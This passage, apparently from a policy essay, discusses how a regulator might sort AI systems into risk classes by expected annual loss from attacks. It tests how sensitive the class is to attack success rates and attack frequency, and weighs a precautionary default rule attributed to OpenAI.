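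An organisation can at least find out how much its judgements matter by recalculating the class with low and high values for each one. Suppose a regulator puts every system with an expected loss above €50,000 a year in the higher class. The second system from the opening example stays in that class whether the attack success rate is 4% or 6%, but drops to the lower class if attackers try only once every five years. Better data on how often attacks occur would therefore help to settle the class, but a more precise adversarial test would not.

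The regulator could also adopt OpenAI's rule and assign the higher class whenever the organisation can't rule it out. Many systems would then start in that class for lack of data, which would be costly for companies that face few attacks. But the rule would give them a reason to keep and share records, and the regulator could lower the class once the records supported a smaller estimate.
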